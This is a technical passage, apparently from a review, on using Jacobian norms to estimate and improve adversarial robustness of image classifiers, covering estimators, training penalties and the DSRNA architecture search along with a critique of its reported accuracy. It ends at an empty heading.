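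These errors matter little in training. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST in batches of 100, using one projection, three projections or the exact Jacobian, and found negligible differences in test accuracy and the final Jacobian norm. The program *jacobian regularizer*, which implements the method, uses one projection by default, and its documentation describes this as sufficient for any reasonable batch size.

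Per-image comparisons need more care because the estimate is unbiased for the squared norm, but its square root is too low on average. With ten classes, the root of a single-projection estimate is an average of 18% below the Frobenius norm in the worst case. Averaging the squared estimates over the images before taking the root avoids most of this bias, but it gives the root-mean-square norm rather than the mean norm.

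### Why the projection does not give the 1-norms

For infinity-norm attacks, the Jacobian norm bound requires the 1-norm of each row, which a random projection cannot provide because it mixes the rows before their norms are computed. The cross terms from this mixing average to zero for squared 2-norms, but not for the absolute values in a 1-norm.

Suppose one network's Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another's has the row (1, 0) twice. Every row has a 1-norm of 1, so both networks have the same Jacobian norm bound. Both also have a Frobenius norm of √2, which random projections recover correctly. But the average 1-norm of the random projection v·J is about 1.27 for the first network and 0.90 for the second, so no single constant factor can convert this average into the bound for both networks.

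Hoffman and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm over the sum of absolute entries because it has an efficient estimator. They justify this choice by noting that the sum lies between 1 and √(K·D) times the Frobenius norm. For CIFAR-10, the upper factor is 175, so in principle the Frobenius norm constrains the sum only loosely.

However, a different choice of v gives the right quantity with the same amount of computation. If v selects a class k at random, one backward pass gives the row J_k, and we can take its 1-norm. Since every class is equally likely, the expected value of this norm is the average 1-norm of the rows. In the example with rows (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the norm is 7 or 4 with equal probability, so the average is 5.5. Multiplying this by a budget of 0.1 gives the bound of 0.55.

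Varga and colleagues tested this kind of sampling as a training penalty, though they used squared 2-norms and aimed to improve ordinary accuracy. The penalty beat their baselines but did slightly worse than random projections. When sampling is used as a measurement, its error depends on how unequal the row norms are. If all rows have the same norm, one sample gives the exact value for that image. If only one of ten rows is nonzero, the typical error is 300% for one image and about 6% when averaged over 2,560 images whose Jacobians have the same norm. With 1,000 classes and one nonzero row, the error after the same averaging is 62%, so ruling out a large error would take many more samples.

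Unlike the Jacobian, the loss gradient is a single vector, so one backward pass is enough to compute any of its norms exactly. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) therefore penalises the loss gradient's dual norm, although this norm also falls when the network becomes more confident without becoming more robust.

### The extra cost of a training penalty

Using the norm as a training penalty takes more computation than measuring it, because the optimiser needs the derivative of the norm with respect to each weight in the network. The program must keep the intermediate results of the backward pass that produced v·J and then differentiate through that pass as well. This is the double backpropagation of Drucker and Le Cun, who had to work out the derivatives by hand. Modern software does this automatically, but storing the extra intermediate results takes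 more memory.

An ordinary training step takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. The forward pass accounts for one, and the backward pass accounts for two because it computes derivatives for both the weights and the layers' inputs. Each projection adds the equivalent of about three more, one to compute v·J and two to differentiate through it. A training step with n projections therefore takes about 1 + n times as much arithmetic as an ordinary one.

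| Penalty | Approximate cost of a training step |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One random projection | 2 |
| Exact Jacobian, 10 classes | 11 |
| Exact Jacobian, 1,000 classes | 1,001 |

The measured times for one projection agree fairly well with the count. Hoffman and colleagues report that training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest increase they observed. They also say that using one projection reduced computation by "orders of magnitude" compared with the exact method, but with ten classes the count implies a reduction by a factor of five or six.

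Before this estimator, the amount of computation the exact method needed had limited use of the idea. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian as a defence in 2014, but thought it would take too much computation and penalised the Jacobian of each layer separately. Sokolić and colleagues implemented the exact penalty in 2017, but penalised layers separately for tasks with many classes. Penalising every layer constrains the network more than penalising the overall Jacobian, and several later papers reported that the layer-wise penalty reduced accuracy on clean images.

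Adversarial training with a ten-step attack adds ten forward and ten backward passes for each training image, which by the same count makes a training step take nearly eight times as much computation. FGSM, a single-step attack, adds only one forward and one backward pass, so training with it takes slightly less computation than training with a Jacobian penalty that uses one projection.

Applying the penalty less often also saves time. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, computing a penalty on another matrix norm takes five products with the Jacobian. Applying it only once every 50 steps added negligible time to training and still improved accuracy.

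Varga and colleagues point out a further complication in differentiating the norm for ReLU networks. A small change in a unit's bias (the constant it adds to its input) doesn't affect the Jacobian unless it switches some unit on or off. The penalty therefore gives no gradient for the biases, and it jumps when a change in the weights switches a unit. They observed no training problems they could attribute to these jumps.

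### Certified bounds

Certificates vary widely in how much computation they need. The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, which takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. The limits usually become too wide to prove anything useful unless the network was trained to keep them narrow.

The linear bounds described earlier are tighter, but they require knowing which ReLU units can switch within the norm ball. This typically means tracing a separate bound back to the input for every hidden unit, so the number of backward calculations grows with the number of hidden units, possibly many thousands, rather than with the number of classes. The bounds on the hidden units also depend on the budget, so finding the largest certifiable radius means repeating the calculation for several budgets. The Jacobian norm avoids this work because it depends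 only on which units are active at x.

### Where the saving matters

Using the Jacobian norm instead of PGD to monitor robustness during training saves a lot of compute. One epoch on CIFAR-10, a single pass over its 50,000 training images, takes as much compute as about 150,000 forward passes. Estimating the Jacobian norm on 2,560 held-out images takes as much as 5,120, or about 3% of that. Running PGD with 40 steps on the same images would take as much as about 207,000, more than the epoch. Researchers can therefore check the Jacobian norm after every epoch, but would normally run PGD much less often.

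When screening many networks, how much computation the Jacobian norm saves depends on whether the networks are already trained. Jung and colleagues took trained networks from an existing catalogue, so the attacks took the most computation and required several computing clusters. At one perturbation budget, PGD on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 810,000 passes per network, roughly 160 times as many as estimating the Jacobian norm on 2,560 images.

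Replacing PGD saves very little computation if each candidate has to be trained from scratch. The catalogue's networks were trained for 200 epochs, which takes about 30 million passes per network if each epoch covers all 50,000 images. PGD at one budget adds less than 3% to this. Only the full set of attacks, which takes up to 370 million passes because of Square, would account for most of the total.

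Screening therefore helps most when the candidates share weights, as in some architecture searches (a later section compares their running times), or when the norm is computed before training. Jung and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norms of all their designs with random weights. Attacks can't measure robustness at that stage because an untrained classifier is already about as inaccurate as guessing. For a single trained network, a strong attack usually takes little compute compared with training, so there is little reason to rely on the Jacobian norm instead.

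## Experiments that train networks to have small Jacobians

If large gradients make a network vulnerable, training it to have small ones should make it harder to attack. Several groups have tested this by adding a gradient or Jacobian penalty to the training objective and then attacking the trained network. These experiments give stronger evidence than a correlation across existing networks, because the experimenter controls the strength of the penalty. But the penalty can also change the margins and the curvature, so smaller gradients may not be the only reason robustness improves.

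### One architecture, many training methods

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of one CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers, changing only the training method and its strength. They compared:

- penalties on the 1-norm and the 2-norm of the loss gradient
- training on a mixture of clean images and images attacked in one step, in the infinity-norm (FGSM) or the 2-norm
- PGD training with seven steps per attack
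- the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which is Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on the differences between the Jacobian's rows

They then attacked every network with PGD at an infinity-norm budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. This is about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or a sixth of the usual 8/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted each network's vulnerability against the average norm of its loss gradient, and the networks fell almost on a single curve. Networks with the same gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, however they had been trained. The researchers also ran FGSM, DeepFool and several other attacks on ten of the networks. The attacks' success rates differed considerably, but vulnerability to each attack rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

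The gradient penalties and all forms of adversarial training, including PGD, lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount for a given reduction in vulnerability. The cross-Lipschitz penalty lowered it more at high strengths.

A short calculation explains why one-step adversarial training should match a gradient penalty. If half of the training loss comes from the clean image and half from the attacked one, then to first order the total is

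½·L(x) + ½·L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)·‖loss gradient‖_q

Training on the mixture with a budget of ε is therefore nearly the same as penalising the dual norm of the gradient with a weight of ε/2. In the experiment, each one-step attack and its matching penalty gave almost identical gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy over a range of strengths. PGD training gave similar curves, even though the calculation covers only a single step.

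### Why the fit may not hold at larger budgets

The near-perfect curve comes from testing one architecture with a tiny budget. Copies of the same network trained on the same data probably have logits of similar scale, so differences in margin are less likely to change the ranking. The experiment provides little evidence of how well gradient norms would compare different architectures.

The budget matters because the gradient at an image can differ from the gradients nearby. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured this on networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, with a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range. The average gradient norm at the original images was only half that at points around them. They suggest that this is why PGD training works better in practice than one-step training, since PGD also reduces gradients away from the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues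 used a budget about 20 times as large, and their conventional network withstood FGSM far better than PGD.

Longer training can also change how much accuracy a network with a given gradient norm loses under attack. On the enlarged images, the gradient norm remained a stable indicator of how much an attack raised the loss, but the drop in accuracy that accompanied a given rise in the loss changed during training. The gradient norms of two networks are therefore easier to compare if both have trained for a similar length of time.

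With weak or no PGD training, the error rate on clean test images fell throughout, but the cross-entropy on the same images began to rise after about 40 to 50 epochs. Vulnerability rose along with the cross-entropy. Stopping training at the lowest cross-entropy made the networks slightly less accurate but considerably more robust.

The gap between gradient norms on training and test images widened as training continued. Such a gap is a problem for any gradient penalty, because the optimiser reduces gradients at the training images, while an attacker will usually target new ones. A small penalty term at the end of training therefore does not establish that the network's gradients are small at new images.

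### Penalising the Jacobian after ordinary training

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) penalised the Frobenius norm of the full Jacobian rather than a norm of the loss gradient. They first trained each network normally and then continued training with the penalty, so the method also works on networks that are already trained.

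They justify the penalty with a lower bound on the linearised distance to the decision boundary in the 2-norm:

r(x) ≥ (smallest logit gap) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

This holds because ‖J_y − J_k‖_2² is at most twice the sum of the two rows' squared lengths, and that sum is at most ‖J‖_F². In the earlier example with rows (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) and a logit gap of 2.2, the lower bound is 0.29 and the linearised distance is 0.40. The bound rises as the Jacobian norm falls, provided the logit gap does not also fall.

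For their main test, Jakubovitz and Giryes used DeepFool to find a small perturbation that changed the network's label for each image. They divided the perturbation's 2-norm by the image's 2-norm and averaged these ratios over the images. The test sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, and a larger average means a more robust network.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
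|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance without reducing clean accuracy. The MNIST comparison slightly favours the Jacobian penalty, because it was added after ordinary training while the two rival penalties were used from the start. However, the three penalties rank in the same order when all are added after ordinary training, with distances of 0.240, 0.300 and 0.342.

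The penalty beat adversarial training, but the version tested was a weak defence. Jakubovitz and Giryes used the original form from Goodfellow and colleagues, which raised the distance by less than 2% on CIFAR-10. The result is therefore little evidence of how the penalty would compare with PGD training.

The Jacobian penalty also did best against FGSM on both datasets. Against the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes the most influential pixels one at a time, it did best on CIFAR-10, but the loss-gradient penalty did better on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the MNIST result to a mismatch between their penalty, which limits 2-norms, and JSMA, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

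### The norm falls further than the distance rises

Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured average Jacobian norms on MNIST, at the original images and at the images DeepFool had altered.

| Training | Norm at original images | Norm at altered images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 0.030 | 0.055 |

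The penalty reduced the Jacobian norm at the original images by a factor of 4.4, but the distance DeepFool found rose by a factor of only 1.7. If the network were linear and the logit gaps had stayed the same, we would expect the distance to rise by a factor of about 4.4 too.

Part of the shortfall comes from gradients growing toward the decision boundary. With the penalty, the norm at the altered images was 1.7 times that at the originals, compared with 1.3 times without it. But even at the altered images, the penalty reduced the norm by a factor of 3.4. Smaller logit gaps probably account for much of the rest, because a network can lower the norm by shrinking all its logits, and cross-entropy discourages this only up to a point. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty improves robustness, but the gain is much smaller than the drop in the norm suggests.

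Adversarial training shows the opposite mismatch. It raised the distance by 8% without changing the norm at the original images, though the norm at the altered images fell by about a quarter.

### Testing the penalty with stronger attacks

In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida also penalised the Frobenius norm, using one random projection per image. They compared this penalty with two common ways of reducing overfitting: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. These are the results on clean test images for a small network on each dataset.

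| Training | MNIST norm | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 32.9 | 98.9% | 115.1 | 76.8% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% | 29.4 | 77.8% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% | 184.2 | 80.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% | 4.0 | 75.4% |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1% | 5.2 | 78.6% |

The Jacobian norm has no fixed relation to clean accuracy here. On CIFAR-10, the networks with dropout have both the highest accuracy and the largest norm. Norms also can't be compared directly across papers, because they depend on the scale of the inputs and logits. Jakubovitz and Giryes's undefended MNIST network has an average norm of 0.14, compared with 32.9 here, but almost the same accuracy.

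Hoffman and colleagues then measured the 2-norm distance at which PGD and C&W changed each image's predicted label, usually for 1,000 test images. PGD took steps of 1/255 and could change no pixel by more than 32/255 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10, while C&W had no such limit. On MNIST, networks trained with the Jacobian penalty were more robust to both attacks than adversarially trained ones, and combining the two defences helped further. The adversarial training was again weak, because it used FGSM with budgets of at most 0.01 (about 2.6/255), far below the perturbations that PGD could use in the test.

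The penalty also helped against C&W on CIFAR-10. Against PGD, results were mixed at large perturbations for networks that combined the penalty with adversarial training. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that PGD is too simple to find the nearest adversarial example reliably. They also report that C&W failed on some images at every perturbation size when attacking a larger network, a ResNet-18. A large enough change can turn any image into one from another class, so these failures are due to the attack. They had not tuned C&W for the ResNet-18, and the network's measured robustness is probably too high.

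Hoffman and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. Stronger penalties generally made the networks more robust, and the researchers write that one can typically double the distance needed to fool a network before accuracy on clean inputs drops much. This dose-response pattern is some of the better evidence that the penalty itself causes the gain, but it does not separate the effect of smaller gradients from the penalty's other effects.

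A preliminary test on ImageNet trained a ResNet-18 with three strengths of the penalty. The penalty improved resistance to PGD attacks, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, and to C&W attacks. It made no visible difference to resistance to random noise, possibly because the ordinary network already resisted noise well. The test shows that the method can work on large images and 1,000 classes, but one training run per strength is too few for a good estimate of the size of the effect.

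### Adversarial training as an operator norm penalty

The Frobenius norm adds up sensitivity in all directions, but an attacker needs only the most sensitive one. Roth and colleagues therefore penalise the operator norm, which measures sensitivity in that direction alone. They show that PGD training already penalises this norm in a special case, because PGD performs nearly the same calculation as a standard method for finding it.

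For the spectral norm, this standard method is the power method. It starts with a random input change v and repeats two steps:

1. A forward pass through the Jacobian gives the output change J·v, which the algorithm rescales to length 1 and calls u.
2. A backward pass gives the weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows with weights u, which becomes the next v after rescaling.

Each round turns v further towards the input change that moves the outputs most. In the earlier example, suppose v starts as a change in the third input alone, which affects only the second output. The true spectral norm is 5.00, and the length of J·v after each round is:

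| Round | Length of J·v |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 4.92 |
| 4 | 5.00 |

PGD also alternates forward and backward passes. The attacker computes the logits at the current point, finds the change in the logits that raises the loss fastest, and passes it back to the input. If the loss is the distance between the clean and the attacked logits, this direction is the same u as in the power method. The two procedures become identical under the following conditions:

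- The norm ball around x is small enough that no ReLU unit switches on or off inside it.
- The attacker maximises the r-norm of the difference between the clean and the attacked logits.
- The step size goes to infinity, so each new perturbation depends only on the latest gradient and not on the previous perturbation.

The theorem covers perturbation and output norms of 1, 2 and infinity. It equates PGD training with a penalty on the value that the power method finds, which can be smaller than the true operator norm. For infinity-norm attacks with the output change measured in the 1-norm or the 2-norm, computing the true operator norm is NP-hard, so neither PGD nor the power method can be expected to find it every time.

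The conditions also differ from ordinary practice. PGD training normally uses finite steps and a cross-entropy loss, which weights the logits by the predicted probabilities. Its perturbations are usually large enough to switch units on or off. Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence still holds approximately if the Jacobian changes little within the norm ball.

Their analysis suggests why penalising the loss gradient may not stop iterative attacks. The loss gradient comes from a single backward pass, so it corresponds to one round of the power method and may be far from the direction that changes the output most. In the two-class example, a step along the loss gradient changes the output by 4.76 per unit of length, close to the maximum of 5.00, but with more classes there are more directions that the gradient can miss.

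This seems to conflict with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that gradient penalties and PGD training gave the same trade-off. The difference may come from the attack budgets, since Roth and colleagues chose the smallest budget at which almost every attack on an ordinary network succeeded, which is probably larger than 0.5% of the pixel range.

### Comparing the operator norm penalty with PGD training

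Roth and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network and a much larger wide residual network. They compared ordinary training, PGD training, a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image, and a global penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights. They adjusted the penalty strengths until clean accuracy matched that of PGD training, so that none of these three methods gained robustness by giving up more clean accuracy than the others. They then attacked the networks with ten-step PGD in the 2-norm or the infinity-norm over a range of perturbation budgets. Using more steps did not change the conclusions.

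Networks trained with a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm were as robust as those trained with PGD, and both were far more robust than ordinary networks. The global penalty barely helped. It also left the Jacobian's singular values (measured at the last hidden layer instead of the logits) almost unchanged, whereas the other two methods reduced them substantially. Weights can be smaller overall without making the network much less sensitive at real images, so a penalty has to act on the Jacobian at those images.

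The perturbations that PGD found also pointed mainly along the input directions with the largest singular values, as the theory predicts. Roth and colleagues then trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives, moving gradually from PGD training to the spectral norm penalty, and again found the two methods equivalent.

This is the closest match between a Jacobian penalty and iterative adversarial training in these experiments, but the penalty saves no computation, because finding the worst direction by the power method takes as many passes as a PGD attack with the same number of steps.

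It also does not isolate the role of the gradient at x, because both successful methods made the networks much more linear around the data. The Jacobian at x described these networks well throughout the norm ball used in training, whereas the largest singular value of an ordinary network's Jacobian grew quickly away from x. Both methods also enlarged, near real images but not at random points far from the data, the regions in which no ReLU unit switches. A network trained in either way therefore has smaller gradients and lower curvature, and its robustness may depend on both.

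One version of the penalty targets curvature directly by replacing the Jacobian norm with the squared distance between f(x) and f(x + εv), where v is the direction from the power method. The two penalties are equivalent in a linear network, but in a nonlinear one the distance also reflects how the Jacobian changes between x and x + εv, which makes the method very close to adversarial training. Measuring how much the gradient alone contributes to robustness would require comparing networks with similar margins and curvature but different Jacobian norms.

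The reported gains in robustness are also uncertain because the main results of all four papers come from attacks that follow gradients, not from AutoAttack or a gradient-free search such as Square. If a penalty makes gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, the measured gain will be larger than the real one.

### Penalising only the most sensitive output

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* proposes penalizing the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of the Jacobian's longest row. The average row length in the Jacobian norm bound is always between 1/K and 1 times this length, so reducing the longest row also limits the bound.

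The method of Roth and colleagues can fail for this norm because it follows whichever output moves most at the start. In the running example, the rows have lengths 5 and 2, so the correct answer is 5. If the random starting direction moves the second output more than the first, the backward pass returns the second row, which again moves the second output most. The algorithm then stays on that row and returns 2. This happens for about 24% of random starting directions. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the paper calculates a failure rate of about 29.5%.

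The new estimator, TwINEst, uses random signs to find the longest row and then computes its length exactly. It relies on the matrix J·Jᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between rows, with the squared row lengths on the diagonal. In the example, the diagonal entries are 25 and 4 and the other two are both −1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each logit a random sign and use a backward pass to add up the rows with those signs.
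2. Multiply the result by the Jacobian in a forward pass, which gives one number per logit.
3. Multiply each number by its logit's sign and average over several draws.
4. Pick the logit with the largest average and compute its row exactly with one more backward pass.

In the example, the estimates are 24 and 3 with equal signs and 26 and 5 with opposite signs. Both pairs of estimates correctly pick out the first row, and the final step computes its exact length, 5. The errors come from the dot product between the rows, and they cancel on average because the signs are random.

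How many draws the algorithm needs depends on how clearly one row stands out. To find the longest row with a failure probability of at most P, it is enough to use more than

8 · ln(2K/P) · B² / Δ²

draws. Here Δ is the difference between the largest squared row length and the next largest, and B is the largest row length in J·Jᵀ after setting its diagonal to zero. In the example, Δ is 21 and B is 1, so a single draw is enough for a failure probability of 1%. If two rows are almost equally long, Δ is small and the guarantee requires many draws, but picking the wrong one then causes little error. The draws are independent and can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of the power method.

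*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* reports that its penalty helps image classifiers generalise to new images better than the penalties of Hoffman and colleagues and Roth and colleagues do. Its evidence on adversarial attacks comes from recommender systems, where the penalty made recommendations more robust. Better accuracy on clean images does not imply greater robustness, so it is still unknown whether this penalty protects image classifiers better than the older ones do.

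## Using the bound to search for robust architectures

Hosseini and colleagues' architecture search, DSRNA (differentiable search of robust neural architectures), rewards robustness as well as accuracy, because a search that rewards only accuracy can produce fragile networks. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that searched architectures were more robust than hand-designed ones to FGSM but less robust to PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021) also reports that PGD succeeded more often against searched networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255.

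### Two nested problems

DSRNA builds on DARTS, an earlier search method that designs one small block of the network, called a cell, and later stacks many copies of it. Each connection in the cell has eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution, max pooling, average pooling, the identity (which passes its input on unchanged) and zero (no connection). During the search, the network runs all the candidates at once and multiplies each output by a positive number, called an architecture variable. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest variables.

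The logits and their Jacobian are differentiable functions of the architecture variables, so the program can improve the design by following gradients, without training every possible cell. If α stands for the architecture variables, w for the weights and B for the Jacobian norm bound, the two problems are:

- Inner: w*(α) = the weights w that minimise the training loss for the design α
- Outer: choose α to minimise validation loss + γ · B, both computed with the weights w*(α)

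The number γ sets how much validation loss can rise in exchange for a smaller bound. Suppose one design has a validation loss of 0.30 and a bound of 5, and another has a loss of 0.32 and a bound of 2. With γ = 0.01, the value Hosseini and colleagues used, the loss plus γ times the bound is 0.35 for the first design and 0.34 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher. The sum has to include validation loss because a network made only of zero operations has a bound of zero, but its output doesn't depend on its input.

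The budget ε only multiplies the bound, so doubling ε has the same effect as doubling γ. Hosseini and colleagues don't give a value of ε for the Jacobian version in their main text, so the actual weight of the robustness term is unclear.

Solving the inner problem exactly would require training the network to completion after every change to α. The program instead takes one gradient step on the weights, treats the result as w*(α), and then takes a step on α.

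The search network has 8 cells and trains for 50 epochs. For CIFAR-10, Hosseini and colleagues then discard its weights, stack 20 copies of the chosen cell into a wider network, and train it from scratch for 600 epochs. They therefore assume that a cell that gives the search network a small Jacobian will do the same for a larger network with different weights. Before training, any large difference between cells must come from components that the √D theorem doesn't cover, such as average pooling and identity connections.

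A second version, DSRNA-CB, replaces the Jacobian norm bound with a certified lower bound. It uses the linear bounds described earlier, multiplying each operation's bounds by its architecture variable. The conference paper adds DSRNA-Combined, which uses the sum of the two robustness scores.

### Accuracy under attack

Hosseini and colleagues compared DSRNA with two families of networks found by architecture search. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020) produced the first family, RobNet, in *When NAS Meets Robustness* by training one large network and fine-tuning many smaller ones taken from it. The second family comes from SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV, two searches introduced in *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*. They apply adversarial perturbations to the architecture variables, not to the images, mainly to make the search more stable.

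The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD with 100 steps and the first AutoAttack column use an infinity-norm budget of 8/255, and the last column uses a 2-norm budget of 1.

| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack, infinity-norm | AutoAttack, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | 82.79% | 52.57% | 50.13% | 46.33% |
| SDARTS-ADV | 97.39% | 56.77% | 55.04% | 40.98% |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | 97.51% | 56.83% | 55.29% | 40.57% |
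| DSRNA-Jacobian | 97.50% | 59.47% | 59.11% | 62.09% |
| DSRNA-CB | 97.42% | 59.93% | 59.24% | 61.87% |
| DSRNA-Combined | 97.51% | 60.71% | 59.83% | 64.51% |

The Jacobian version beats the best baseline by 2.6 points under PGD and comes within half a point of the certified version. Hosseini and colleagues averaged the DSRNA results over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.24 points under PGD. They don't specify whether each run repeated the search or only retrained one chosen cell. If they only retrained, the deviations don't include variation between searches, and the half-point difference between the two versions may be due to chance.

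For ImageNet, they reused the cell they found on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the ImageNet results at a budget of 2/255 and the MNIST results at 0.3.

| Network | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, AutoAttack | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | 37.14% | 32.96% | 87.28% | 86.85% |
| SDARTS-ADV | 46.54% | 41.58% | 97.31% | 95.29% |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | 46.59% | 41.79% | 97.33% | 95.86% |
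| DSRNA-Jacobian | 43.79% | 43.81% | 96.82% | 96.28% |
| DSRNA-CB | 45.39% | 44.05% | 97.34% | 97.01% |

Under PGD, DSRNA-Jacobian's accuracy is almost three points below that of SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV on ImageNet, and slightly below theirs on MNIST. Under AutoAttack, it is ahead on both datasets. AutoAttack is the stricter test, but its ImageNet results are strange. At the same budget, it reduced the baselines' accuracy by about five points more than PGD did, but reduced DSRNA-Jacobian's accuracy no further.

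### Search time

Hosseini and colleagues ran each search on a single GTX 1080Ti graphics card. The Jacobian version's search on CIFAR-10 took 0.4 GPU days, according to both the text and the table in the conference version of their paper. The 2020 preprint also gives 0.4 in the text but has 1.0 in a table, probably because of an error or an older measurement. The certified version took 4.0 GPU days, so the Jacobian version was ten times as fast, or four times if the 1.0 figure was right. An ordinary PC-DARTS search of the same space takes 0.1 GPU days.

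The conference paper also includes a shortened certified search, with smaller batches and early stopping, that took 0.5 GPU days. The network it found reached 57.82% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps. Hosseini and colleagues present this as evidence that the certified version beats the baselines even without its longer search, but the Jacobian version reached 59.47% in slightly less time. If the search is limited to a day or less, the Jacobian norm looks like the better choice, although the smaller batches may have hurt the certified search.

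### What the search contributed

The preprint's main text describes no adversarial training or other defence for the final networks. The conference version gives some training details. Hosseini and colleagues used Jacobian regularization for the DSRNA, SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV networks, and adversarial training for the RobNets. The comparison with RobNet therefore reflects differences in both architecture and training. The comparison with PC-DARTS-ADV is fairer and suggests that most of the robustness comes from the regularization and that the search adds a few points.

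Even those few points may not come from the bound. The natural control would be a cell from the ordinary PC-DARTS search, trained with the same Jacobian penalty, but the results include only its accuracy without attacks (97.43%), so we can't tell how much the robustness term improved the cell found with it.

Hosseini and colleagues also do not report Jacobian norms for the final networks or the correlation between the bound and attack success. They report certified radii for five of the networks. On CIFAR-10, the average infinity-norm radius ranks the five in the same order as accuracy under PGD with 100 steps. On MNIST, the rank correlation is 0.7, because DSRNA-Jacobian has the second-largest radius but the fourth-highest accuracy. Five networks are too few to establish much, and these figures test the certificate rather than the Jacobian norm.

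The certified radii provide some evidence that doesn't depend on any attack. DSRNA-Jacobian's search never used certificates, but its average certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.0048, almost the same as DSRNA-CB's 0.0049 and higher than PC-DARTS-ADV's 0.0040. Its advantage over the baselines is therefore probably real for very small perturbations. But 0.0048 is only about 1.2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so the certificates can't confirm 59% accuracy at 8/255.

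### Too accurate for a robust network

DSRNA-Jacobian's accuracy under attack is plausible by itself. In the list of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, publish with their benchmark, 59.11% would fall between the 35th and 36th of 75 defended CIFAR-10 networks at the same budget. The top entry has 73.71%. (Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 75.28% for a network that Croce and colleagues put second with 73.10%, so the exact record depends on the source.)

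The 97.50% accuracy that DSRNA-Jacobian supposedly reaches without attacks is much harder to believe. The top entry in the list classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly, and no defended network there exceeds 95.23%. The list's conventionally trained network, which has zero robust accuracy, is also 2.7 points below DSRNA-Jacobian's figure.

Architectures differ in accuracy even without robust training, so a fairer test is how much accuracy a network loses by becoming robust. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. All 96 were less accurate than their counterparts, by 7.6 points on average. Among the 41 with an exact architectural match, the smallest loss was 2.2 points. DSRNA-Jacobian is no less accurate than the ordinary PC-DARTS network from the same search space.

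This would have been a remarkable result when the paper came out. In an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to November 2020, the most robust network trained without extra data had 57.14% robust accuracy and 85.29% clean accuracy. DSRNA-Jacobian would have beaten it on both, with clean accuracy 12 points higher, using only 3.5 million parameters and no adversarial training. Compact networks usually do worse. *RNAS-CL* (2023) reports between 37.17% and 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack for three of them.

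The penalty Hosseini and colleagues name doesn't explain the result either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties lower clean accuracy by about as much as adversarial training does for the same gain in robustness, even at tiny budgets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' curvature penalty, which also needs no adversarial training, has 38.50% robust and 83.11% clean accuracy on the 2020 leaderboard. Another entry, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, kept 93.79% clean accuracy but had only 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. That method shapes the Jacobian differently from DSRNA, so its failure doesn't show that DSRNA fails too.

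### Possible explanations

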